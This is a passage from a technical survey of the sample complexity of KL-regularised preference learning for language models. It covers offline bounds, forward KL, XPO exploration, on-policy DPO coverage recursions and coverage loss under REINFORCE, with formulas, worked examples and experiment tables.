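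The proof first replaces the regret with a comparison in which both policies face the same rival. The rival's play then becomes an ordinary reward, so the quadratic bound applies. Two errors remain, one from the estimated preferences and the other from the difference between the rival the learner expected and the one it faced. The second error raises the exponential factor to $e^{8/\beta}$. The full constant is about 95,000 for $\beta=1$ and about $10^{39}$ for $\beta=0.1$. It grows without limit as the penalty vanishes, which is consistent with the impossibility theorem.

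### The accuracy at which the fast rate begins

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, settle the question for finite sets of $S$ prompts and $A$ responses, up to logarithmic factors. The data are noisy numerical rewards for responses from the reference policy, and the reward of each response to each prompt needs its own estimate. With $C=C_\infty(\pi^*_\beta)$, a version of KL-PCB that computes its penalty from sample counts has regret of order

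$$\frac{SAC}{\beta n}\quad\text{if }\beta\ge\sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}},\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}}\quad\text{otherwise.}$$

No algorithm can do better in either range by more than a logarithmic factor. At the boundary, both expressions equal $\beta$, so the fast rate applies only to regrets smaller than $\beta$. If $SAC=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.1$, for example, the fast rate begins at about 100,000 samples. A million samples bring the regret to about 0.01, compared with 0.03 at the slow rate.

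Rashidinejad and colleagues' bound for plain reward with one best response contains the coverage coefficient but not the factor $A$, the number of responses. The extra factor comes from ties. Suppose 30 responses are equally likely under the reference, and ten of them are equally good and better than the rest. A policy that always gives the same one of the ten has a coefficient of 30. The KL-regularised optimum spreads its probability over all ten, even as $\beta$ approaches zero, so its coefficient is only 3. The learner still has to tell good responses from bad ones among all 30, and the smaller coefficient doesn't reflect that difficulty.

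### Forward KL

Some training methods use the opposite divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, which averages the log ratio over the reference's responses. This "forward" KL mainly punishes a policy for dropping responses that the reference gives. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, assume numerical rewards between 0 and 1 and a reference policy that generates the data and gives every response positive probability, however small. The optimum is then

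$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\lambda(x)-r^*(x,y)},$$

where $\lambda(x)$ exceeds every reward and makes the probabilities add up to one.

This formula does not cap the density ratio at a value like $e^{1/\beta}$. If one response has reward 1, all others have reward 0 and $\beta<1$, the optimal policy gives the good response with probability about $1-\beta$, no matter how rare it is under the reference. Forward KL therefore depends on pessimism even more than the usual penalty does.

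The argument that moves the worst case to $\gamma=0$ fails here, because the sign of the derivative is no longer clear. Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead combine an exact formula for the regret with a convexity inequality and obtain a bound of

$$\frac2\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w(x,y)^2\,e(x,y)^2\big],\qquad w=\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}.$$

The average here contains $w^2$, whereas the corresponding average for the usual KL penalty contains $w$. The extra ratio adds a coefficient to the sample size, which is of order $C^2SA/(\beta\varepsilon)$ for finite sets and $C\,D^2_{\pi^*}\log\mathcal N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ for a general reward class, with $C=C_\infty(\pi^*)$. The lower bound of $SA/(\beta\varepsilon)$ uses a uniform reference, so it does not show whether the factors of $C$ are necessary. As with the usual penalty, the rate returns to $1/\varepsilon^2$ when $\beta$ is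 small enough.

### Competing on plain reward

A policy with zero regret on the KL-regularised objective can still get much less reward than the policy with the highest expected reward. In the three-response example with $\beta=0.1$, the KL-regularised optimum has an expected reward of 0.507, barely above the base model's 0.504, while always giving the second response yields 0.55. If staying near the reference is valuable in itself, for instance because it keeps responses varied, this is the intended result. If the penalty is only a safeguard against reward errors, expected reward without the penalty is the better measure.

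For any comparator $\pi^c$, the definition of $J_\beta$ gives

$$J(\pi^c)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big[J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^c\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

To bring the plain regret below $\varepsilon$, one can allow $\varepsilon/2$ for each term, which means setting $\beta=\varepsilon/(2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^c\|\pi_{\text{ref}}))$. In the worst case, $\beta$ must shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Even with a perfect reward model, if two responses are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by $\beta$, the regularised optimum gives the worse one 27 per cent of the time and loses $0.27\beta$ in expected reward.

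Substituting this $\beta$ into the pessimistic bound gives a sample size of order

$$\frac{4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^c\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\,D^2_{\pi^*}\log\mathcal N}{\varepsilon^2},$$

so the advantage over ordinary learning disappears. The coefficient also belongs to $\pi^*_\beta$ and not to $\pi^c$. As $\beta$ shrinks, $\pi^*_\beta$ concentrates on the response with the highest reward, which the data may hardly cover. The older pessimistic argument avoids this. Because the lowered reward never exceeds the true one, the plain regret is also at most $\mathbb E_{\pi^c}[r^*-\hat r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^c\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This bound requires coverage of $\pi^c$ alone, at the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate. The protection comes from the lowered reward and not from the KL penalty.

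Greedy sampling does far worse because its factor $e^{2/\beta}$ becomes $e^{4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^c\|\pi_{\text{ref}})/\varepsilon}$, which is about $10^{40}$ for the comparator with a KL divergence of 2.33 nats and $\varepsilon=0.1$. With $n$ comparisons, the exponential factor is at most $\sqrt n$ only if $\beta$ is at least $4/\log n$, and the penalty term then leaves a plain regret of order $1/\log n$. Huang and colleagues' lower bound for DPO has the same order. DPO is greedy learning in another form, so the fast rates are consistent with the finding that KL is too weak.

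The chi-squared penalty behaves differently under both measures. Zhao and colleagues (2025) show that if the goal contains the penalty $\frac\beta2\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the penalised regret is at most $\frac1\beta\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]$, with no coverage coefficient and no need for pessimism. Their simulations agree: with the KL penalty, a reference with worse coverage led to higher regret, while with the chi-squared penalty the curves nearly coincided once the sample was large. Returning to plain reward adds $\frac\beta2\chi^2(\pi^c\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the best $\beta$ gives a regret of

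$$\sqrt{2\,\chi^2(\pi^c\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}.$$

This matches χPO's dependence on the comparator's coverage, up to a constant.

### A fixed margin between the best responses

The worst cases for plain reward involve responses whose rewards differ by about $\varepsilon$. If the best response to every prompt leads by a fixed margin, the regularised policy under a perfect reward model loses plain reward only in proportion to $\exp(-\text{margin}/\beta)$, so $\beta$ can shrink much more slowly as $\varepsilon$ falls. Kang goes further, ignoring the randomised policy and measuring the plain reward lost by always giving the response that the fitted reward ranks highest.

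Kang assumes that the comparisons come from the reference policy and that the reward class is compact and contains the true reward. The best response must also score higher than every other response by at least a fixed margin under every reward in the class. Any candidate reward that ranks the wrong response first then has a higher expected training loss than the true reward, by at least a fixed amount. The probability that such a candidate fits the data best falls exponentially in the number of comparisons $n$, so order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons are enough for an expected loss of $\varepsilon$.

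This is consistent with the lower bound of order $1/\varepsilon$ for penalised regret, which also counts errors in the probabilities of all the other responses. Coverage is still needed, and it now affects the constant $c$ in the bound, which has the form $e^{-cn}$. This constant is proportional to the square of the smallest difference in training loss, measured on the reference's responses. If two candidates disagree only about a response with reference probability $10^{-8}$, that difference is at most of order $10^{-8}$, and the theorem requires more than $10^{16}$ comparisons.

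In a simulation with six responses and up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the decline in lost reward better than a $1/n$ curve, with an $R^2$ of 0.88 against 0.66 on a logarithmic scale. The true rewards had a margin of at least 0.27, but the fitted class did not satisfy the margin assumption because it included a reward function that rates all six responses equally.

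## Gathering new comparisons: XPO and on-policy DPO

If the base model almost never gives a particular good response, a fixed set of its samples contains almost no information about that response, and changing the loss or the penalty cannot add any. Collecting new comparisons during training can help, but only if the policy used to generate them starts to produce the good response. XPO (exploratory preference optimisation) changes the DPO loss so that the policy tries responses that the existing comparisons barely cover. On-policy DPO keeps the DPO loss and relies on each round of training to improve the data for the next.

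### How long passive sampling takes

Online DPO explores passively, drawing responses from the current policy and relying on chance for variety. Suppose a prompt has two responses with rewards 1 and 0, and the base model gives the better one with probability one in a million. With $\beta=0.05$, the KL-regularised optimum gives the better response 99.8 per cent of the time, so its coverage coefficient $C_\infty$ is about a million. Until the better response appears, every comparison pairs the worse response with itself. Such a comparison adds the same amount to the DPO loss for every policy, so training on it doesn't change the policy. On average, the better response first appears after about 500,000 comparisons, and until then the penalised regret stays at 0.31.

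Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove a general version. For small $\beta$ they construct a problem with two responses in which, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in its first $\frac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds has a penalised regret of at least 1/8. That is about 134,000 rounds for $\beta=0.01$ and 36 billion for $\beta=0.005$. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, express the same result through coverage: in the worst case, online DPO needs at least order

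$$\min\big\{C_\infty(\pi^*_\beta),\;e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\big\}$$

labels, where rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The exponential is simply the largest value that $C_\infty(\pi^*_\beta)$ can take.

The bound in REBEL's theorem also worsens as the comparator's coefficient, $C_\infty(\pi^*)$, grows. Fresh samples correct mistakes only about responses the policy already gives.

### XPO's exploration bonus

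In each round, XPO draws one response from the current policy $\pi_t$ and another, $\tilde y$, from the reference policy, and asks a judge to compare them. It then chooses the next policy by minimising, over all comparisons so far,

$$\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;\sum_i\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_{+,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_{+,i}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_{-,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_{-,i}\mid x_i)}\right).$$

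The first sum is the exploration bonus, with a weight $\alpha>0$, and the second is the DPO loss. The bonus lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy gave, which leaves more probability for others. The DPO loss counteracts this wherever the comparisons show that the reference policy's responses are good.

The closed-form solution behind DPO explains why this counts as optimism. If $\hat r$ is the reward that a policy implies, then $\beta\log\pi(\tilde y\mid x)$ equals $\hat r(x,\tilde y)-\beta\log Z(x)$ plus a term that does not depend on the policy. Lowering its average over the reference's responses therefore means raising

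$$\beta\log Z(x)-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r(x,y)].$$

Since $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the highest penalised reward that any policy can reach under $\hat r$, the difference is the largest improvement over the reference that is possible under $\hat r$. Among rewards that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO favours the one with the largest such improvement. The offline version of VPO adds the same kind of term with the opposite sign, which makes it pessimistic.

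In the example with two responses, the first comparisons are uninformative, so the bonus alone determines the next policy. That policy gives the unseen response as often as the policy class allows, and a judge soon finds it better. Drawing $\tilde y$ from the reference policy keeps a familiar response in the comparison. Xie and colleagues warn that if both responses come from $\pi_t$, the algorithm can fail to explore even when the reference policy covers the good responses well.

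### Coverability

XPO may still have to try many kinds of unfamiliar response before it finds a good one. Xie and colleagues measure how many by the coverability of the policy class $\Pi$. For a single prompt, it is

$$C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)=\min_{\mu}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\max_y\;\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

Coverability is the all-policy coefficient of the best sampling distribution, which the learner does not need to know. It also equals $\sum_y\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\pi(y)$. If $\pi(y)\le C\mu(y)$ for every policy and response, then summing over responses shows that $C$ is at least this sum. Choosing $\mu$ proportional to $\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\pi(y)$ gives equality. Coverability therefore cannot exceed the number of responses or the number of policies in the class.

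In the earlier three-response example, the largest density ratio to the base over all policies is 100, while the coverability is 3, which uniform sampling attains. A class of 1,000 policies has a coverability of at most 1,000, even if most of them favour text that the base model would almost never write. But if the class contains every policy, the coverability is the number of possible responses, which is far too large to be useful. Exploration helps only when the class has enough structure that trying some responses can rule out many policies.

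Xie and colleagues assume that $\Pi$ contains the KL-regularised optimum $\pi^*_\beta$ and that $|\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})|\le V_{\max}$ for every policy in it. With a suitable $\alpha$, the best policy from $T$ rounds then satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2T}{T}}.$$

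The number of comparisons needed is proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms. It does not depend on the reference policy's coverage and has no factor exponential in $1/\beta$. One can therefore shrink $\beta$ along with $\varepsilon$ to compete on unregularised reward, which was infeasible with greedy sampling. The number still includes a factor of $e^{2R_{\max}}$, which SE-POPO was designed to avoid.

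### Optimism and pessimism

Optimism removes the comparator's error from the regret, whereas pessimism removes the learned policy's. If the value estimated with the fitted reward is at least the comparator's true value, the comparator's error adds nothing to the regret. The learned policy's error remains, but the next round samples from that policy, so its errors soon show up in the data.

To turn this into a bound, XPO's proof compares each $\pi_t$ with the policies before it. Write $S_{t-1}(y)=\sum_{i<t}\pi_i(y)$ for the total probability that earlier policies gave a response, let $\mu$ be the best sampling distribution, and write $C$ for the coverability. Then

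$$\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\frac{\pi_t(y)}{S_{t-1}(y)+C\mu(y)}\right]\;\le\;2C\log(1+T).$$

A term is large only when $\pi_t$ gives responses that earlier policies rarely gave. Those responses then count towards $S$, so they cannot make many later terms large. Maximum likelihood keeps the total squared error over past rounds at about $\log|\Pi|$, so Cauchy–Schwarz gives an average regret of order $\sqrt{C\log|\Pi|/T}$, ignoring logarithms of $T$ and the reward constants.

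Optimism is a bad strategy for a fixed dataset. In the earlier bandit with 21 responses, an optimistic learner adds the confidence widths that the pessimistic learner subtracted, so it picks a response with a single sample and loses 0.25 in expected reward. It cannot correct this mistake with fixed data. If it can collect new rewards, about 50 samples of each poor response are enough to bring that response's upper bound below the best one's, and the learner settles on the best response after roughly 1,000 samples in total.

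Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that a common form of exploration bonus has no effect. If the bonus is the highest penalised reward under $\hat r$, it equals $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the learner can raise it without changing the policy by adding a constant to every reward. Their argument does not apply to XPO's formula, because it subtracts the reference policy's average reward, which cancels any such constant. XPO's term also meets their test for optimism, that the bonus should favour a response more strongly the rarer it is under the reference policy. The later *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets the bonus for each pair of responses by how uncertain their reward gap remains after all past comparisons.

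Computation is a more serious difficulty. The bonus makes XPO's objective non-convex, even for policies that are log-linear in fixed features, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimise as $\beta$ shrinks. Their theorem bounds the number of comparisons needed, assuming that the minimiser can be found.

### The base model still determines the computing cost

Foster and colleagues separate two costs: the number of responses that someone has to score, and the number that the model has to generate. They study linear softmax policies,

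$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a vector of $d$ features that the learner sees only for responses it has generated. With rewards between 0 and 1, any algorithm that scores fewer than an eighth of all possible responses must, on some problem whose optimum has $C_\infty\le C$, generate at least order

$$\min\big\{e^{\beta^2d/2},\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;C\big\}$$

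responses. With $\beta=0.05$ and $d=8{,}000$, this is $C$ or 22,000, whichever is smaller.

The proof constructs a problem with one good response that the base model rarely gives. A policy $\pi_\theta$ is unlikely to give that response unless $\theta$ points almost exactly in the right direction. The learner can either search through directions, which takes exponentially many attempts in $d$, or sample from the base model until the good response appears, which takes about $C$ draws. XPO can use fewer labels on such a problem, but finding its next policy requires the same kind of search.

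Generating text usually costs less than having people judge it, so it may be acceptable for the number of generated responses to depend on $C$. Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling algorithm makes this tradeoff. It first draws many pairs from the base model and collects scores only for pairs whose feature differences are unlike those already scored. The number of scored pairs depends on $d$, not on $C$. The algorithm then fits a linear reward, sets the reward gap to zero wherever the scored pairs leave it uncertain, and samples from the resulting softmax policy. This truncation keeps density ratios near $C$ for most prompts, so rejection sampling from the base model needs about $C$ draws per response.

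For $\varepsilon\le\beta$ and rewards between 0 and 1, SpannerSampling needs about $d^2/(\beta\varepsilon)$ scores and generates about $Cd^4/(\beta^4\varepsilon^2)$ responses. With $d=10$, $\beta=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $C=1{,}000$, that is 100,000 scores and $10^{15}$ responses. Both counts are polynomial, as Foster and colleagues intended, but generating that many responses is far from practical.

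They also prove that no method that explores only through softmax policies in the class, as XPO does, can be efficient in both labels and computing time. This proof assumes a randomised version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with a deterministic algorithm. Since a deterministic algorithm is a special case of a randomised one, the randomised version is also false, and the result about XPO is no longer proven. The refutation does not provide an efficient way to run XPO. OpenAI also refuted the hypothesis with its own algorithm, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that this algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. The lower bound in terms of $C$ does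 not use the hypothesis and still holds.

Exploring token by token can greatly reduce computation. Foster and colleagues define a token-level coefficient, the largest ratio of $\pi^*_\beta$'s next-token probability to the base model's, given the same preceding text. For the 500-token response in which every token is 1.02 times as likely, this ratio is 1.02, compared with about 20,000 for the whole response. Their multi-turn algorithm generates a number of tokens that is polynomial in the token-level coefficient. It must be able to restart generation from any partial response, which is easy with a language model. It also requires the optimal policy to be a linear softmax at every token, which a reward that is linear in the features does not guarantee.

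### Combining old and new comparisons

Developers often have a large set of old comparisons and can afford only a limited number of new ones. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds a sample of the old comparisons to XPO's data in every round. This method, HPO, differs from Song and colleagues' HyPO, which collects no new labels.

For rewards linear in $d$ features, let $d_{\text{hyb}}$ be the number of directions in feature space about which the old comparisons say almost nothing. HPO's regret after $T$ new comparisons is then at most of order

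$$R_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{d\cdot d_{\text{hyb}}}{T}},$$

up to logarithms. If $d=100$ and the old data are informative in 90 directions, only ten remain to explore, and HPO needs a tenth as many new comparisons as it would with no useful old data. The old comparisons need not contain any of the optimal policy's responses, because comparisons of poor responses also reveal what the features are worth.

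Bose and colleagues prove that learning from $n$ comparisons of only one kind, old or new, gives regret of at least order $\sqrt{d^2/n}$ on some problem, and conclude that HPO beats both. The argument is convincing for a purely online learner, which ignores the old data, but the offline lower bound comes from an unfavourable dataset, for which $d_{\text{hyb}}$ may also be close to $d$. In a simulation with 500 responses, 100 features and 500 old comparisons from the reference policy, HPO reached lower regret than purely online or offline methods given the same total number of comparisons.

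### One round of on-policy DPO

In practice, most online training uses no exploration bonus. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) examines why it still works so well. In each round, the algorithm it analyses draws $n$ prompts, samples two responses to each from the current policy, has a judge compare them, and minimises the ordinary DPO loss on this new batch alone. The reference policy in the loss is always the base model $\pi_0$.

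Policies have the form $\pi_\theta\propto\pi_0\exp(\theta^\top\phi)$ with feature vectors of length at most 1. The target $\pi^*$ is the KL-regularised optimum, and its parameters $\theta^*$ have length at most $R$. (This $R$ limits the parameters, not the rewards. Kim and colleagues take $\beta$ to be about $1/R$, which keeps reward gaps to about 2 at most.)

Because comparisons reveal only feature differences, Kim and colleagues measure coverage by how much the features vary. Let $V(\pi)$ be the covariance matrix of the features of a policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The coverage coefficient of $\pi^*$ relative to $\pi$ is the smallest $C$ for which

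$$u^\top V(\pi^*)\,u\;\le\;C\,u^\top V(\pi)\,u\qquad\text{for every direction }u.$$

The coefficient $C$ is large when the target's responses vary a lot in formality and the sampling policy's hardly vary. It never exceeds the largest density ratio and can be much smaller. The quantity $C(r)$ denotes the largest coefficient relative to any policy whose parameters are within distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. It equals 1 at $r=0$ and is at most $e^{2r}$ in general.

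Suppose the current policy is within distance $r_k$ of the target. Fitting the new batch makes the average squared error in reward gaps small for pairs from the current policy. Switching to pairs from the target multiplies this error by at most $C(r_k)$, which is the change-of-distribution inequality in terms of features. If the target's features vary by at least some fixed amount in every direction, a small error in reward gaps implies a small distance between parameters. The new distance therefore satisfies

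$$r_{k+1}^2=\xi\,C(r_k),$$

where $\xi$ is proportional to $R^2/n$, ignoring logarithms, and also depends on the number of features and on how much they vary.

The whole result comes from the recursion, in which a smaller distance means better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. As an example, suppose $R=7$, $C(r)$ grows exponentially from 1 to 1,000 as $r$ goes from 0 to 7, and the batch size is chosen so that $\xi=0.01$.

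| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 23 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 1.1 | 0.11 |

After that, the distance barely changes, because only a larger batch can reduce $\xi$. If all the data came from the base model, the coefficient would stay at 1,000, and reaching the same distance would take about 880 batches instead of four. However, the first batch has to be large enough. With a fifth as much data per round, the first update guarantees a distance of only 7.07, which is no better than the starting distance, so the recursion never improves the guarantee. On-policy DPO therefore still needs enough data at the beginning to overcome the base model's poor coverage, as Xie and colleagues' lower bound requires, but not in later rounds.

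The improvement depends on both where the samples come from and how the policy is updated. Huang and colleagues showed in 2026 that policy-gradient training, which also samples from the current policy, can lose coverage as it proceeds.

### How much the improvement saves

Let $\varepsilon$ be the distance from $\theta^*$ that the learner wants to reach, and let $C=C(R)$. Any method that learns only from the base model's pairs needs, in the worst case, at least order $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. On-policy DPO needs a total of order

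$$\max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\log\frac R\varepsilon\right\}.$$

If we drop constants and set $R=7$, $C=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the offline figure is 10 million comparisons. For on-policy DPO, the first expression is 490,000 and the second is about 6,600, so the total is 490,000. In Zhao and colleagues' two-stage method, the coverage coefficient similarly adds to the number of comparisons instead of multiplying it.

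The advantage of on-policy sampling is largest at high accuracy. The penalised regret is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the learned policy to the target, which is at most the squared distance. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the regret is therefore at most 0.000014. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the regret is at most 0.036, and the same formulas give 4,000 comparisons offline and about 2,600 on-policy.

The formulas also leave out factors that depend on the number of rounds and the number of features $d$. Using the full batch in every round multiplies $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ by the number of rounds. In the first example this is about $\log(R/\varepsilon)=6.6$, which brings the on-policy total to 3.2 million. Kim and colleagues show that if $C(r)$ grows faster than $r^2$, the batches can shrink from round to round before one large final batch provides the precision, which removes this factor. The number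 of features matters more. Their upper bound for on-policy DPO exceeds the lower bound by an extra factor of order $d$, while on-policy training saves only a factor of $C/R^2\approx20$ in the example. A language model's last layer has thousands of features, so the theorems establish an advantage for on-policy training only if the base model's coverage is very poor.

### Two rounds with an optimal design

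Kim and colleagues also describe a method that avoids $C$ altogether. It borrows from the theory of experimental design, which chooses what to measure before seeing any results. A G-optimal design is the sampling distribution that makes the largest uncertainty in any prediction as small as possible. For $d$ features, a classical theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz shows that the best achievable value is

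$$\max_y\;\phi(y)^\top M^{-1}\phi(y)=d,\qquad M=\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\big[\phi(y)\phi(y)^\top\big].$$

For example, if each of $d$ responses has its own feature, the optimal design samples them equally often, no matter how rare some are under the base model.

Kim and colleagues adapt the design to comparisons in two steps. They compute one design over the responses to each prompt, centre the features on its average, and compute a second design to decide how often to use each prompt. Training takes two rounds, each with half of its data from the current policy and half from the design. The first round estimates every reward gap well enough that the resulting policy covers the target, and the second round uses samples from that policy to reach the desired accuracy. A batch of order $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ is enough, where the error is now averaged over the target's own responses.

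This does not contradict Foster and colleagues' lower bound on computation, because the design picks responses directly rather than sampling them from the model. For a language model, that would mean optimising over every possible response to every prompt. Many of the chosen responses would also be ones that no model is likely to write and that judges might find hard to compare.

### Experiments with fresh labels

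Kim and colleagues compared on-policy and offline DPO on TL;DR summaries, using a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and five runs of each method. On-policy DPO improved over five rounds, while offline DPO levelled off early and then declined. The offline runs made five passes over the pairs from the first round, so they had a fifth as many labelled pairs. The experiment does not test the theorem's comparison, which is of how many labels each method needs to reach the same accuracy.

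For general chat, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts and had a reward model label the responses. They also tried REBEL and two related methods: preference distillation, which trains on the reward model's preference probabilities instead of binary choices, and calibrated REBEL, which subtracts a small multiple of $\log(\pi_t/\pi_0)$ from each reward. The table gives length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the starting model scored 32.0. Offline training made three passes over the data, or five for REBEL.

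| Method | Offline | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – | – |
| Preference distillation | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.9 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| Calibrated REBEL | – | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

On-policy training finishes well ahead of offline training for all three methods that have an offline version, though three on-policy rounds again use more labels than three passes over one dataset. Scores on six tests of general knowledge and reasoning differed little between offline and on-policy DPO. Kim and colleagues had predicted REBEL's late decline, because its repeated updates concentrate the policy on the highest-scoring response instead of approaching $\pi^*$. But the decline is less than a point, and ordinary variation between runs could explain it. None of these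 experiments measured a coverage coefficient, so they support on-policy training but do not show that better coverage explains its success.

The theory also relies on linear softmax policies, for which the DPO loss is convex and policies with similar parameters give every response similar probabilities. Neither property is guaranteed for a neural network trained in all its layers. To extend their analysis of reward distillation to general function classes, Kim and colleagues have to assume that coverage improves smoothly as the average error falls, since a function can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about a few responses.

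Finally, the theorem assumes a judge that chooses each response with the true Bradley–Terry probability. With an imperfect judge, training converges just as fast, but to the policy that the judge's preferences imply. This can hurt performance badly, as in Zhang and colleagues' runs with randomly flipped labels, where iterative DPO finished far behind offline DPO.

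## Policy-gradient training: how coverage is lost, and resetting the reference

On-policy DPO gains coverage from round to round because each fit brings the policy closer to its target. PPO and GRPO, the best-known training algorithms, instead use policy gradients to raise expected reward in small steps, and coverage can get worse even while the reward improves. Huang and colleagues prove this in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* and propose strongly penalising departure from the reference policy while repeatedly updating the reference. They take the reward function as given, so it could be a program that checks answers or a reward model fitted to comparisons.

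### REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO

REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, samples responses from the current policy and moves the parameters along the gradient of expected reward,

$$\nabla J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

Suppose there is one prompt and each response has its own logit $\theta_y$, a score that the softmax function turns into a probability. The gradient then has a simple form:

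$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-J(\pi)\big).$$

A response's logit rises if its reward is above the current average, at a rate proportional to the response's probability. The policy therefore learns rare responses slowly, however good they are.

PPO reuses each batch of responses for several gradient steps and clips the density ratios that this requires. It usually trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO instead uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. In the common setup that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the KL penalty applies at each token and the reward model's score arrives at the end of the response.

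### Response coverage and best-of-N

Huang and colleagues measure coverage by how often a policy gives an optimal response. Let $\mathcal Y^*_x$ be the set of responses to prompt $x$ with the highest reward. The response coverage of a policy is

$$C_{\text{resp}}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal Y^*_x\mid x)}\right],$$

the average number of draws needed to see an optimal response. As with the other coefficients, larger means worse. It equals $C_1$ for a particular comparator, the policy that samples from $\pi$ and keeps only optimal responses. No other optimal policy has a smaller $C_1$ relative to $\pi$.

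Let $C$ be the response coverage of the base model, and let $p$ be the probability that the base model gives an optimal response to a given prompt. Best-of-$N$ sampling fails to draw any optimal response to that prompt with probability $(1-p)^N$, which is at most $1/(Np)$. The average failure rate over prompts is therefore at most $C/N$, and $N=C/\varepsilon$ samples per prompt keep it below $\varepsilon$.

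With a single prompt and $p=1/6$, 26 draws bring the failure rate below 1 per cent, far fewer than the 600 the formula gives. The formula gives a larger number because it allows for coverage that varies between prompts. If 2 per cent of prompts have $p=1/250$ and the rest always get an optimal response, $C$ is again about 6, but reaching a 1 per cent failure rate takes 173 draws.

Huang and colleagues call a training algorithm coverage-preserving if the numbers of responses and gradient steps it needs are polynomial in $C$, $1/\varepsilon$ and the complexity of the policy class. Best-of-$N$ suggests this should be achievable.

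### Losing the best response while reward rises

One of their examples has a single prompt and 102 responses. The best response has reward 1, the second-best has 0.8, and the other 100 have 0. The table shows the results of running REINFORCE with exact gradient steps, a learning rate of 1, and a KL penalty to the base model with coefficient $\beta=0.042$.

| Step | Best | Near-best | Other hundred | Expected reward |
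|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 33.3% | 60.4% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 6.16% | 36.9% | 57.0% | 0.36 |
| 5 | 5.3% | 52.8% | 41.9% | 0.48 |
| 10 | 3.7% | 70.3% | 26.0% | 0.60 |

In the first step, the near-best response's logit rises by 0.157 and the best response's by only 0.042, because the near-best response is more than five times as likely. As the near-best response becomes more likely, every other response becomes less likely, including the best one. The best response's probability eventually falls to about one in 2,000, while the expected reward is just below 0.80.

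At that point there is almost no gradient left. The derivative for the best response's logit is $\pi_t(\text{best})\,(1-J(\pi_t))$, so with a regret of 0.2 it is about 0.0001. Analyses of REINFORCE express this dependence as

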